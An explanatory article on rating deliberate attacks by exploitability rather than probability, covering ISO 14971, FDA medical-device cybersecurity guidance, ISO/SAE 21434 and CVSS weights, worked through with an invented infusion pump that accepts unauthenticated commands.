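# Rating deliberate attacks by exploitability instead of probability: medical devices, road vehicles and AI misuse

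## How safety engineers estimate risk, and why deliberate attacks are different

Safety engineers usually measure a risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity. This works well for parts that wear out, crack or short-circuit, because engineers can count those failures, but it works less well for deliberate attacks. For attacks on medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends rating how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness. The road-vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434 includes a similar rating for attacks on cars. People who have to judge whether someone will misuse an AI system face much the same choice between using a probability they can hardly estimate and rating how easy the misuse would be.

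### Probability and severity under ISO 14971

Medical-device makers take their definition of risk from ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). This international standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as electricity, and a hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard.

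ISO's companion guidance, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), splits the probability in two. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises. P2 is the probability that the situation, once it exists, leads to harm. Multiplying them gives the probability of harm:

P = P1 × P2

Where several independent events must come together to create the hazardous situation, P1 is itself the product of their probabilities.

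Take an infusion pump, the bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose (with invented figures) that a chip in its motor driver short-circuits in 1 of every 5,000 infusions and runs the motor at full speed. A flow sensor should notice that the drug is moving faster than the set rate and stop the motor, but 1 time in 20 it fails to. The patient then receives too much of the drug with probability

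P1 = 1/5,000 × 1/20 = 1/100,000

Many drugs have some safety margin, and a nurse may step in, so suppose that one such overdose in five causes serious injury. P2 is then 1/5 and P is 1/500,000, or two serious injuries per million infusions. On a sample scale in ISO's guidance, where each band spans a factor of ten, this counts as "remote" (at least one in a million but less than one in 100,000). A sensor ten times as reliable would move it down to "improbable". The method is attractive because manufacturers can use it to estimate how much a better sensor would reduce the risk.

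Severity has its own scale, from negligible (inconvenience or temporary discomfort) to catastrophic (death), and one hazardous situation can lead to harms at several points on it. In a worked example in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, cracked insulation and a removed cover expose a user to a live 220-volt wire with a P1 of 1 in 100,000. Once exposed, the user has a 1 in 10 chance of discomfort, a 1 in 100 chance of a burn and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Manufacturers usually plot each harm's severity and probability on a grid, and ISO lets them decide which cells are acceptable.

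Engineers estimate probability from records of earlier designs, experiments, simulations, reports on devices already in use and, where those are lacking, expert judgement. These sources give a usable figure for many random faults, which have physical or chemical causes such as corrosion and wear. Probability is harder to estimate for systematic faults. These are mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance, such as software that has no provision for a full database, and they stay hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers them. ISO advises manufacturers to focus on preventing such faults rather than estimating how often they will occur. The guidance on ISO 14971 lists sabotage alongside software failure among the cases where probability is difficult to estimate, though attacks also pose some difficulties of their own.

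### A pump that accepts commands without authentication

Now give the pump a wireless link to the hospital network, and software that carries out any command to change the infusion rate without checking who sent it. The missing check is authentication, and its absence is a vulnerability: a weakness in a system that an attacker can use. A threat is anything that could cause damage by way of the weakness, for instance an extortionist who has broken into the hospital's network. An exploit, as the FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) has it, is an instance in which a threat makes use of a vulnerability, by accident or on purpose, and could thereby affect the device's safety. (Security researchers also use the word for the program or technique that does the job.)

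Real pumps have had this weakness. *Hospira Plum A+ and Symbiq Infusion Systems Vulnerabilities* (2015), an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, reports that three Hospira pump models accepted firmware, pump commands and drug libraries (the dosing limits stored on the pump) from unauthenticated devices on the host network. Hospira had not confirmed the claims about firmware and commands for two of the three models. An attacker with low skill could have used all but two of the vulnerabilities in the advisory, and exploits for some of them were already public. *Baxter Sigma Spectrum Infusion Pump (Update A)* (2022), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the same kind of weakness in another maker's pumps. NIST, the US standards institute, lists changes to prescribed doses among the threats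 in its guide to securing wireless pumps.

A device that is easy to break into can still be hard to use to hurt someone. CISA's *Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities* describes another Hospira pump, which gave full administrator rights without a login to anyone who could reach it over the network. According to Hospira, though, nobody could operate it remotely, because a clinician had to program the dose at the pump before any drug flowed. An intruder could tamper with the drug library and hope the clinician would then enter a dangerous dose, but that is a much less certain way to hurt someone. The example pump lacks this safeguard, so an intruder can change the rate with a command alone.

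### What a probability of attack would require

To put a probability on the abuse of this pump, an engineer would lay out the attack path, the sequence of steps that leads an attacker from a starting point to the harm:

1. Someone decides to attack this hospital.
2. The attacker gets a foothold on its internal network.
3. The attacker finds the pumps and learns the format of their commands.
4. The attacker raises the rate on a pump with a patient attached.
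5. The overdose injures the patient before the staff notice.

Each step needs a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. Clinicians can help estimate step 5, which is the same as P2. Hired testers can attempt steps 2 to 4 and report how far they got and how long it took. There is almost no evidence for estimating step 1, which depends on how many people want to hurt patients, or to extort money by threatening to, and why they would pick this hospital this year. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the probability of an attack often depends on motivation, financial gain and opportunity, none of which is easy to estimate.

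Manufacturers still judge how likely attacks are. After ICS-CERT listed eight vulnerabilities in a Smiths Medical syringe pump, the company said it was "highly unlikely" that anyone would exploit them in a clinical setting, according to RAPS (2017), a society of regulatory professionals. The company may well have been right, but its estimate was not a number, so it can't be multiplied by P2 to calculate the probability of harm.

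Numerical forecasts do exist. The entry for one of the Hospira weaknesses in a public database, OpenCVE's *CVE-2015-3956* (2019), includes an estimate from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model of which vulnerabilities attackers will use in the next 30 days. It stands below 1 percent, beside a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. But the forecast is for exploitation of any kind, anywhere, and an engineer who wants the chance that somebody changes a dose in a particular hospital cannot read it off that figure. (Specialists disagree about how far better data could close the gap.)

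### Four differences from random failure

Whether a pump short-circuits does not depend on which drug it is delivering, so the motor example used a P2 of 1/5, an average over everything the hospital infuses, including mild drugs. An attacker can choose a pump that is delivering an opioid at night on a ward with few nurses, where P2 may be close to 1. An engineer can then no longer multiply a P1 and a P2 that were each estimated across all infusions, because the attacker creates the hazardous situation where it will do the most harm.

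Attackers also adapt to defences. The flow sensor catches 19 out of 20 runaway motors by comparing the actual flow with the set rate. It catches none of the attacks that change the set rate, because the flow then matches, and a sensor ten times as reliable would catch none of them either. Network defences have the same weakness. The Hospira pumps in ICS-CERT's advisory listened for connections on five ports, which are numbered channels for network traffic, and Hospira told its customers to close two. Unlike a random fault such as a corroded contact, an attacker who finds those two closed can look for the other three. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) warns that protective measures may become less effective as new methods of attack emerge. According to ISO's guidance, once details of a vulnerability are on the internet, the probability that someone exploits it can go quickly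 from "remote" to "every time".

The same method of attack works on every unit. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 pumps, each running one infusion a day. At 1 fault per 5,000 infusions, a motor driver fails somewhere in the hospital every five days on average. Two or more fail on the same day about once every two months, and ten on the same day practically never. Suppose instead that an attacker has a 1-in-5,000 chance each day of getting into the network and sending a false command to all the pumps. Each pump's daily chance of trouble and the average number of pumps in trouble are the same as before, but a successful attack puts 1,000 patients at risk in one afternoon. A probability calculated separately for each pump doesn't show this difference.

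An attack can spread beyond one hospital. The FDA pointed out in 2016 that a single vulnerability might affect every device in a manufacturer's range, and ICS-CERT found the weaknesses in the Plum A+ similar to those in the LifeCare PCA. Design mistakes are also present in every unit, but without an attacker these systematic faults may stay dormant for years because the inputs that trigger them rarely occur together. An attacker can search for those inputs and send them to every pump within reach.

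Past cases of deliberate attack are also scarce. When the FDA warned hospitals that an unauthorized user could change the dose on Hospira's Symbiq pump, neither the agency nor the company knew of any injured patient or any unauthorized access in a healthcare setting, according to Health Data Management's *FDA Issues Cyber Alert for Remotely Accessible Infusion Pumps*. For random faults, a clean record is good evidence that failures are rare. If a part has never failed in a million infusions, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails fewer than about three times per million. But this assumes that the next million infusions will resemble the last million. Once someone publishes a method of attack, a clean record from the years before no longer supports that conclusion.

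Attacks on hospitals in general are not rare. The FDA cites the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospital systems and medical devices worldwide, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to send patients elsewhere. But in both cases, criminals locked computers for money. No one knows how much such cases should count towards the probability that someone alters a dose.

### Rating the ease of an attack instead

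Under ISO's guidance, a manufacturer that can estimate only one of P1 and P2 can set the other to 1. If it cannot estimate the probability of harm at all, it should judge the risk by severity alone. Using severity alone is cautious, but it gives every vulnerability that could kill a patient the same rating, whether a teenager could exploit it from home or a specialist would need six months and a stolen pump.

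Ratings of ease restore that distinction by leaving out step 1 of the attack path, the decision to attack, and grading the difficulty of what follows. Exploitability, the FDA's term, is how easily, and by what technical means, a threat can use a vulnerability. Attack feasibility, the term in ISO/SAE 21434, rates the ease of carrying out a whole attack path as very low, low, medium or high. The two ratings can differ. Anyone already on the hospital network can easily exploit the missing authentication on the example pump, but the whole path also includes getting onto that network, which may be hard. Neither rating is a probability, and a "high" on either scale does not mean that an attack is more likely than not.

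In the United States, manufacturers submit such assessments to the FDA before a device goes on sale. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies to include cybersecurity information in most applications to market internet-capable devices. The FDA recommends, but does not require, that the risk assessment focus on exploitability. For road vehicles, the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets the rules. Its *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a national approval authority to refuse type approval, the permission to sell a vehicle type, if the manufacturer has not carried out an exhaustive risk assessment. The regulation defines risk, without mentioning probability, as the potential that a threat will exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities and so cause harm. UNECE does not prescribe the attack feasibility rating either, and the regulation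 mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what the authority's assessors should know.

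## How the FDA's exploitability assessment works

In two guidance documents, the FDA recommends rating how exploitable a vulnerability is. The first, issued in December 2016, covers vulnerabilities discovered after a device goes on sale. The second is for companies applying to sell a new device, and the FDA issued the latest of its several versions on 3 February 2026. The 2016 document explains how to rate exploitability in more detail, and the FDA still referred manufacturers to it in 2026.

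### Rating a vulnerability in a device on sale

Under the 2016 procedure, a manufacturer assesses how exploitable a vulnerability is and how severe the harm to a patient would be if someone exploited it. The manufacturer takes into account existing protections, including compensating controls (safeguards outside the device, such as a network setting that blocks unauthorized connections to a pump).

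In 2016, the FDA wrote that the probability of an exploit is often very difficult to estimate, because of factors such as the complexity of the attack and the availability of ready-made exploits and toolkits. It said it was acceptable for a company without data to use a "reasonable worst-case estimate" or set the probability to one, both of which are conventions in ordinary device safety. But it suggested that companies instead use a scoring tool made for vulnerabilities, which would also help them decide how urgently to respond.

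With the probability set to one, adding the missing authentication to the example pump would not change its calculated risk. The manufacturer would still have no data on how often people attack pumps, so the probability would stay at one, and the worst harm would still be a fatal overdose. A scoring tool can reflect the improvement because its score depends on what an attacker would have to do.

The FDA gave version 3.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public method that computes a score from a fixed set of metrics, as an example of such a tool. It listed eleven of these metrics as factors in exploitability. Several belong there: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, whether a user has to do something first, and how mature the available exploit code is. But three others measure the attack's consequences, namely how badly it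 damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. A company that uses the whole score as its exploitability rating therefore counts some of the harm twice, once in the score and again under severity. The FDA left these three metrics out of a shorter list in the appendix, but it advised companies only to consider carefully how a tool weights its factors.

For severity, the agency offered five levels from the 2007 edition of ISO 14971:

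- **Negligible:** inconvenience or temporary discomfort
- **Minor:** temporary injury or impairment that needs no professional medical care
- **Serious:** injury or impairment that does need professional care
- **Critical:** permanent impairment or a life-threatening injury
- **Catastrophic:** death

A leak of medical records does not count as patient harm on this scale, though the agency still wanted companies to protect them.

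The manufacturer can then combine the two ratings in a matrix. The FDA gave a sample with exploitability on one side and severity on the other, but it left companies to define their own criteria for an acceptable risk. One company's matrix might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Exploitability | Negligible | Minor | Serious | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Controlled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled |
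| Medium | Controlled | Controlled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled |
| Low | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |

A risk is controlled if the residual risk of patient harm, meaning what remains after protective measures, is acceptably low. Otherwise it is uncontrolled. The FDA acknowledged that some cases would not be clear-cut, but it asked manufacturers to choose one category because their next steps depend on the choice.

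### What the verdict leads to

A fix for a controlled risk usually counts as a routine update, and the manufacturer generally need not report it to the agency at the time. Federal regulations do require a report on an uncontrolled risk. The FDA said it did not intend to enforce that requirement if the manufacturer met four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events connected with the vulnerability.
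- Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, it tells its customers, identifies interim protections and draws up a plan for a fix.
- Within 60 days, it distributes a fix that brings the residual risk down to an acceptable level.
- It takes an active part in an organisation through which companies share information about threats.

Two of the agency's eight worked examples start with an open communication port that the device does not use. In one, a design feature prevents anyone from loading unauthorized firmware remotely. An attacker would need physical access, so the manufacturer finds the risk controlled and closes the port as a routine update. In the other, the device lacks that feature, so the manufacturer finds the risk uncontrolled, although nobody has reported a death or serious injury.

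In another example, a researcher tells a manufacturer that an unauthorized person could reprogram its implanted device because of a hard-coded password (one written into the software). The manufacturer knows of no attack and rates the exploitability as "moderate". But the harm could be permanent impairment or death, so the risk is uncontrolled, as it would be in the matrix above.

Compensating controls can change the risk assessment before a patch is ready. In one of the examples, a manufacturer learns that its device has a vulnerability security researchers already know about. It tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks and judges the risk controlled once they do. It still distributes a patch within 60 days because hospitals cannot leave the device disconnected permanently.

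### "Likelihood" in the 2016 guidance

The FDA was not consistent about what it wanted companies to rate. In the introduction to its 2016 guidance, it wrote that the assessment depends on the "likelihood of exploit", the effect on the device and the severity of harm. In the section on procedure, it used "exploitability" instead of likelihood. A footnote gives the ISO 14971 definition of risk, which includes probability. When a company doesn't have a fix yet, the agency suggests giving customers a strategy to reduce "the probability of exploit".

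The agency probably regarded exploitability as a workable substitute for a likelihood that companies could not estimate, though its wording may just be loose. Rating exploitability instead of likelihood matters when an attack is easy but few people have a reason to carry it out, because a company can then no longer argue, as Smiths Medical did about its syringe pump, that the attack is highly unlikely in practice.

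The worked examples support the stricter reading. No manufacturer in the eight examples lowers its rating because attackers lack a motive, and in three of the four cases with uncontrolled risk, the manufacturer knows of no injury. The FDA recommended analysing threat sources, including their intent, but gave no rule for lowering a score based on intent.

The FDA warned that if a manufacturer does not remedy an uncontrolled risk, the agency may consider the device to have "a reasonable probability" of causing death or serious health consequences, and may take enforcement action. The agency may therefore infer a probability of harm from the company's judgment that the risk is uncontrolled, even if the company made that judgment without estimating any probability.

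### Why the 2026 guidance rejects probabilities

By 2026 the FDA had taken a firmer position. In section V.A.2 of the premarket guidance, it says that cybersecurity failures can be intentional or unintentional, so the risks are difficult to predict, meaning that nobody can quantify the likelihood of an incident from historical data or modelling. It concludes that security assessments should focus on exploitability. The agency adds that this differs from the fundamental approach of ISO 14971, and gives that as a reason for treating security and safety as distinct but connected processes.

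This argument is rather weak. Engineers can often count unintentional failures, so having a mixture of intentional and unintentional ones does not by itself make prediction impossible. The agency also moves from "difficult" to "not possible" within one sentence, whereas in 2016 it said only that estimating the probability was often very difficult.

In a webinar published as the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), Matthew Hazelett, a cybersecurity policy analyst at the agency, gave a better reason for companies to use exploitability instead of probability. He said that cybersecurity risks depend on a human actor or a cybersecurity threat that traditional methods cannot model. This reason is specific to attacks, and it fits the difficulty of estimating whether anyone will decide to attack a given hospital.

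In a draft of the premarket guidance, the FDA (2022) made a stronger claim, that cybersecurity failures "do not occur in a probabilistic manner". This is doubtful, since people can assign probabilities to human decisions even with little evidence. The final text is easier to defend because it is about what assessors can estimate rather than about the failures themselves.

### Rating a device before anyone has attacked it

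A manufacturer preparing an application has less information than one responding to a report about a device in use. In the September 2023 version of the guidance, the FDA said that three of the CVSS metrics from 2016 may not apply to unreleased software. They cover how mature the exploit code is, whether a fix is available and how much confidence there is in the report of the vulnerability. Before a pump goes on sale, there is usually no published exploit for it, no official fix and no outside report.

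The FDA lets manufacturers deal with this either by assuming the worst case and adding suitable protective measures, or by justifying a lower rating and explaining how they control the risk. For the pump, the worst case would be that working attack software is in circulation and anyone on the network can use it. The justification for a lower rating has to hold for the product's whole life, and the FDA expects exploitability to rise over that time. The choice between these options resembles the 2016 one between assuming a probability of one and using a scoring tool, except that a worst-case exploitability rating can fall once the manufacturer adds protection.

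The application should also include:

- the methods for scoring each risk before and after mitigation
- the acceptance criteria, which define how low a score has to be
- the method for transferring security risks into the safety assessment

The score before mitigation helps show whether a low final score means that the vulnerability never mattered or that protection depends on a single measure. Stating the criteria beforehand makes it harder for a company to adjust them to fit the results. The agency says the criteria should account for the device's whole life, since security problems may be harder to fix once it is on the market. A company might reasonably set a stricter limit for a new design than for a device that thousands of patients already rely on.

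### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The FDA used the same words to argue against probabilities in September 2023 and February 2026. It also updated the guidance in June 2025 to identify the information it generally considers necessary under section 524B, the law on internet-capable devices, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). In *Cybersecurity Guidance Update from FDA on June 27, 2025* (2025), the device-security firm CyberMed counted about 1,300 tracked changes between the 2023 and 2025 texts but found that the core requirements were the same, with exploitability still used instead of probability. The February 2026 revision was minor and mainly matched the guidance to new rules on quality management, as DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains.

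The FDA made two small cuts to the passage between 2023 and 2026, more likely in the larger revision of June 2025. It removed the sentence about CVSS metrics that may not apply to unreleased software. It also removed a reference to vulnerability scans, leaving only penetration testers (people a company engages to try to break in) as an example of who might find a weakness. Neither cut affects the method, but the first makes the text harder to follow because the next sentence still begins "In these instances", which no longer refers to anything.

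### Vulnerabilities that attackers already use

The FDA is stricter about vulnerabilities in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, CISA's public list of weaknesses that attackers have used. The FDA wants manufacturers to design these out of the device, because a device that contains one exposes its users to attacks that are already happening.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers eliminate or mitigate other known vulnerabilities. If some risk remains, the manufacturer should treat it as reasonably foreseeable and consider further measures. In some cases the manufacturer can transfer the risk to the hospital, provided the hospital receives the relevant information from it and can manage the risk.

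The stricter treatment makes sense because somebody has already exploited each vulnerability in the catalogue outside a laboratory. Usually a manufacturer does not know whether anyone will attempt an attack or whether it would work in practice. The known attack may have been on an office computer, but medical devices often contain the same commercial or open-source components, and an exploit written for one product may need little adaptation for another. Designing out the vulnerability would normally mean updating or replacing the component. A rule on the hospital's firewall might make the attack harder, but it would leave the vulnerability in the device.

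Manufacturers can find such components with a software bill of materials, an inventory of all the software in a device. The FDA recommends that applications list every known vulnerability in those components, including any in the catalogue, and that companies keep checking the catalogue after the device goes on sale. Finding no matches is only weak evidence that a company's own code is free of flaws. The example pump's missing authentication would not appear in the catalogue until someone had attacked it.

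### The infusion pump before and after authentication

Suppose the manufacturer of the example pump is preparing an application and uses the invented matrix above. It starts with a threat model, an analysis of how someone could attack the system and what would stop them. The FDA recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay the messages on it, so the manufacturer doesn't count the hospital's own defences. The attacker still has to find the pumps and learn the format of their commands, but neither is very hard for someone who can read the traffic, so exploitability is high. The worst harm is a fatal opioid overdose, so severity is catastrophic, and the risk is uncontrolled.

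The manufacturer then adds authentication. Each command carries a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The pump ignores any command whose code doesn't match, including any that an adversary has altered. An adversary could still record a genuine command to raise the rate and replay it the next day with its valid code, so each command also needs a counter or time stamp for the pump to check.

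How far the exploitability rating falls depends largely on the authentication key. The FDA measures the strength of authentication by the time and other effort an unauthorized party would need to defeat it, and warns that even good cryptography depends on keeping the keys secret. If every pump contains the same key, someone who extracts it from a second-hand pump can send commands to all the others. This resembles the hard-coded password in the 2016 example, whose exploitability the manufacturer rated as moderate. At medium exploitability, the risk of catastrophic harm is still uncontrolled.

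The manufacturer has a much better case for a low rating if each pump has a different key, stored in a tamper-resistant chip. It would also help if penetration testers had tried and failed to get past the authentication. The agency also recommends requiring a physical action, such as pressing a switch, for operations that could cause harm. If a nurse has to press a button on the pump before a large increase takes effect, a remote attacker cannot complete the attack alone.

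After mitigation, the risk is rated as low exploitability with catastrophic severity. The company marked that combination, in the bottom right-hand cell of its matrix, as controlled. The severity is unchanged because authentication does not reduce the harm from a false command that gets through. If the cell had been marked uncontrolled, even the strongest authentication would not have been enough. The company would have had to make the harm less severe, for instance with a mechanical limit on the flow.

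Even with authentication, an adversary who can drop messages can still block a genuine command to lower the rate, and the manufacturer needs to rate that attack separately. The matrix also does not distinguish an attack that kills one patient from one that kills a hundred. The FDA asks for a "multi-patient harm view", which describes how the system would resist or respond to an attack on many devices at once, and notes that such risks may need a different assessment.

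### Passing security risks to the safety assessment

The FDA recommends a safety risk assessment and a separate security risk assessment. The security assessment may include threats to a company's business or reputation, which are outside the agency's review of safety and effectiveness. But a false command to a pump belongs in both assessments because it can injure a patient.

Moving a risk from the security file to the safety file is awkward because the two files rate risks differently. For a broken motor driver, the pump's safety file contains a severity and the two probabilities P1 and P2. For the false command, the security file contains a severity and an exploitability rating of "low". The agency asks manufacturers to describe how they make the transfer but does not prescribe a method. A company could enter "low" as "remote" on ISO's sample scale, but that would bring back the kind of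 number that the agency believes nobody can estimate. It would be more honest to carry over the severity and the verdict and record the probability as unknown.

Two documents from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) help companies organise this work. AAMI TIR57, a technical information report, describes a process for managing security risks and links it to and from the safety process. ANSI/AAMI SW96, a standard, sets specific requirements for managing security risks over the whole life of a device. Of the two, the FDA's 2023 guidance cited only TIR57. The June 2025 version cites both, according to CyberMed.

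The security and safety teams have to inform each other because a protective measure in one area can create a risk in the other. On the pump, authentication might lock out a nurse who urgently needs to change the rate while the login server is down. The security team has to tell the safety team about that hazard. The safety team might respond by adding an emergency code that bypasses the login. But an attacker could use the code too, so the security team has to assess the new vulnerability.

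SW96 uses the risk management framework of ISO 14971, even though the FDA contrasts its own approach with that standard. The framework is mainly a sequence of tasks: identify the risks, estimate and evaluate them, control them, and keep monitoring. A company can follow this sequence but rate exploitability where a safety engineer would estimate a probability. The FDA considers a report of the kind described in TIR57 and SW96 sufficient to support this part of an application. The report should summarise the evaluation methods, the protective measures and the residual risk, and let a reader trace each risk from the threat model to the tests.

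### What is optional and what is law

The FDA states that its guidance is not binding and that manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. In these documents, "should" means that the agency recommends something but does not require it. The matrix, CVSS and even designing out the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue are therefore only recommendations. A company could still set the probability to one, as the agency accepted in 2016, or use a different rating method and explain why it is suitable.

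Section 524B, by contrast, is binding. For the devices it covers, the manufacturer must provide a software bill of materials and a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after the device goes on sale, and must have processes that give reasonable assurance of the device's security. It must patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and critical vulnerabilities that could cause "uncontrolled risks" as soon as possible. The FDA interprets that phrase by referring to its 2016 guidance. The section does not require an exploitability matrix, but a manufacturer using another method must still identify which vulnerabilities could cause uncontrolled risks, because it cannot leave those until the next scheduled update.

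## Ratings computed from CVSS metrics or from the attack vector alone

The road-vehicle standard, ISO/SAE 21434, does not prescribe how to rate attack feasibility, but its Annex G gives example methods, which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) compares. One method uses CVSS, the scoring tool that the FDA suggested to device makers in 2016. The manufacturer multiplies four CVSS metrics and converts the result into a rating. In another method, the rating depends only on the attack vector, meaning where the attacker must be.

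### The four exploitability metrics

FIRST, the association of incident response teams that maintains CVSS, defines four exploitability metrics in version 3.1 and gives each value a weight. A higher weight means an easier attack.

| Metric | Value | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attack can cross routers, possibly from anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
| | Adjacent | The attacker must be on the same local network or within radio range | 0.62 |
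| | Local | The attack runs through an account, program or file on the device | 0.55 |
| | Physical | The attacker must touch the device | 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attack works every time | 0.77 |
| | High | Success depends on conditions the attacker does not control | 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| | Low | The attacker needs an ordinary user's rights | 0.62 |
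| | High | The attacker needs an administrator's rights | 0.27 |
| User interaction | None | Nobody else has to do anything | 0.85 |
| | Required | Another person has to act, for instance by opening a file | 0.62 |

The weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50 if the attack also affects components under separate access control, which FIRST calls a change of scope. The calculations below assume no such change.

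The analyst assumes that the attacker has already found the vulnerability and knows the target well. Someone who wants to send false commands to the example pump must first learn the command format, but that work does not count towards attack complexity. The analyst also ignores defences a particular hospital has added, such as its own firewall rules. FIRST provides separate, optional metrics for such defences.

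### From the metrics to a feasibility rating

Multiplying the four weights and a constant gives the exploitability value E:

E = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Take the pump before it has authentication. It accepts commands from anywhere on the hospital's internal network, and FIRST's instructions are to choose "network" even if the attacker must already be inside such a network. The attack works every time and needs neither an account nor anyone's help, so

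E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

This is the highest value the formula can produce. If the pump accepted commands only over a direct radio link, the attack vector would be "adjacent":

E = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

The lowest possible value is 0.12. The example in ISO/SAE 21434 cuts the range between the two extremes into four nearly equal bands:

| E | Attack feasibility |
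|---|---|
| 2.96 to 3.89 | High |
| 2.00 to 2.95 | Medium |
| 1.06 to 1.99 | Low |
| 0.12 to 1.05 | Very low |

The networked pump therefore rates high and the radio-only pump medium.

The four metrics allow 48 combinations, which are spread unevenly across the bands even though the bands themselves look even. Of these, 27 rate as very low, 12 as low, 8 as medium and only one as high. The high rating belongs to the networked pump with no obstacles to attack, and a single obstacle is enough to lower it to medium. E would fall to 2.84 if the nurse had to press the confirmation button, or if the attacker needed an ordinary user's password, because the two requirements have the same weight.

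An E of 2.84 can thus describe an attacker in the next room, one with a stolen password or one who has to trick a nurse. A manufacturer would want a different defence against each. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish its vector string, a line of abbreviations that records the value chosen for every metric.

Two obstacles together can lower the rating further. Suppose the manufacturer adds authentication but puts the same key in every pump. An analyst could treat extracting the key from a second-hand pump as high attack complexity, which gives an E of 2.22, still medium. If the attack also requires the nurse to press the button, E falls to 1.62, which is low.

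### Rating by attack vector alone

The simplest method in the annex uses the attack vector alone and needs no arithmetic. A network attack rates high, an adjacent one medium, a local one low and a physical one very low. The networked pump again rates high and the radio-only pump medium.

Engineers can rate a system by attack vector alone before anyone has written the software, because they need to know only how the parts connect. But the rating cannot reflect most protective measures. A networked pump rates high even with the best authentication available, and the manufacturer could lower the rating only by removing the network connection.

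The two methods can give different ratings. A local attack with no other obstacle has an E of 2.52, which is rated medium, but it is rated low by attack vector alone. Any attack that needs physical contact is rated very low under both methods, however easy it is in other respects.

### Where the weights come from

The CVSS Special Interest Group, the FIRST committee that maintains CVSS, described a set of real vulnerabilities using the metrics and judged how severe each one was. It then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula to bring the scores into line with these judgements. No version matched them all, so FIRST accepts a score up to half a point outside the intended severity band. The committee was fitting the base score, which combines exploitability with impact. The vehicle method uses only the exploitability part of the formula, which nobody fitted for use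 on its own.

Jonathan Spring and colleagues objected in 2018 that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification, as Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues recount in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023). The metrics are ordered categories. Their definitions justify ranking a low-complexity attack as easier than a high-complexity one, but not scoring it as 1.75 times as exploitable (0.77 against 0.44). Small changes in the weights can also change a rating. If FIRST had given adjacent attacks a weight of 0.65 instead of 0.62, the radio-only pump would have an E of 2.97 and rate high.

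The maintainers answered with an experiment, reported in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022). Twelve members of the committee ranked 66 combinations of metric values, which cover 90 percent of the entries in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Each expert compared two combinations at a time, chose the more severe one or called them equal, and indicated whether any gap was large. The researchers merged the 12 rankings by a voting procedure, then looked for the set of scores that fitted the merged ranking and lay as close as possible to the CVSS scores. The two sets of scores differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

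Mell and colleagues concede that FIRST's specification gives no reason for the constants, or for a term raised to the 15th power in the part that handles changes of scope. But they conclude that people can use the equation as an "opaque box" because it reproduces its maintainers' beliefs.

It does seem to do that, but the experiment used no data on attacks, so it can't show whether the maintainers are right about how easily attackers succeed. The experts also agreed with each other less than one might infer from the figure of 0.13. On average, two experts gave different answers for 22.5 percent of the pairs, and for 14.4 percent they put the two combinations in opposite orders. One expert repeated the exercise and contradicted the first attempt on 27.9 percent of pairs. Voting smooths out such differences. Because the experiment tested the base score, it offers little support for using E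 by itself.

### Severity is not risk

As Wunder and colleagues note, FIRST emphasises that CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. But 56 percent of the 196 CVSS users they surveyed used it in risk assessments.

The pump shows what can go wrong. When the scope does not change, the base score is the sum of E and an impact value, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

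Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. A false command to raise the rate corrupts the pump's settings but reveals no data and leaves the pump running, so I is 0.56 and C and A are 0. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60, and the base score is 7.5. If a different flaw let the same attacker read every patient record on the pump without changing anything, the loss would be of confidentiality instead of integrity. The base score would still be 7.5, although only the first flaw could kill someone. Spring and colleagues made a similar criticism in later work on CVSS and medical devices. FIRST says that threats to life are outside the scope of CVSS and that users should consider them separately.

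ISO/SAE 21434 largely avoids this problem, because a manufacturer takes only E from CVSS and rates the harm on a different scale.

E does not measure how likely an attack is either. CVSS has an optional metric for likelihood, exploit code maturity, but it can lower the score by no more than 9 percent and is not part of E. EPSS, the forecasting system, does try to estimate likelihood. E partly reflects likelihood through the attack vector, because FIRST gives network attacks the highest weight on the assumption that more people could attempt them. Having more possible attackers makes an attack more likely without making it easier for any one of them.

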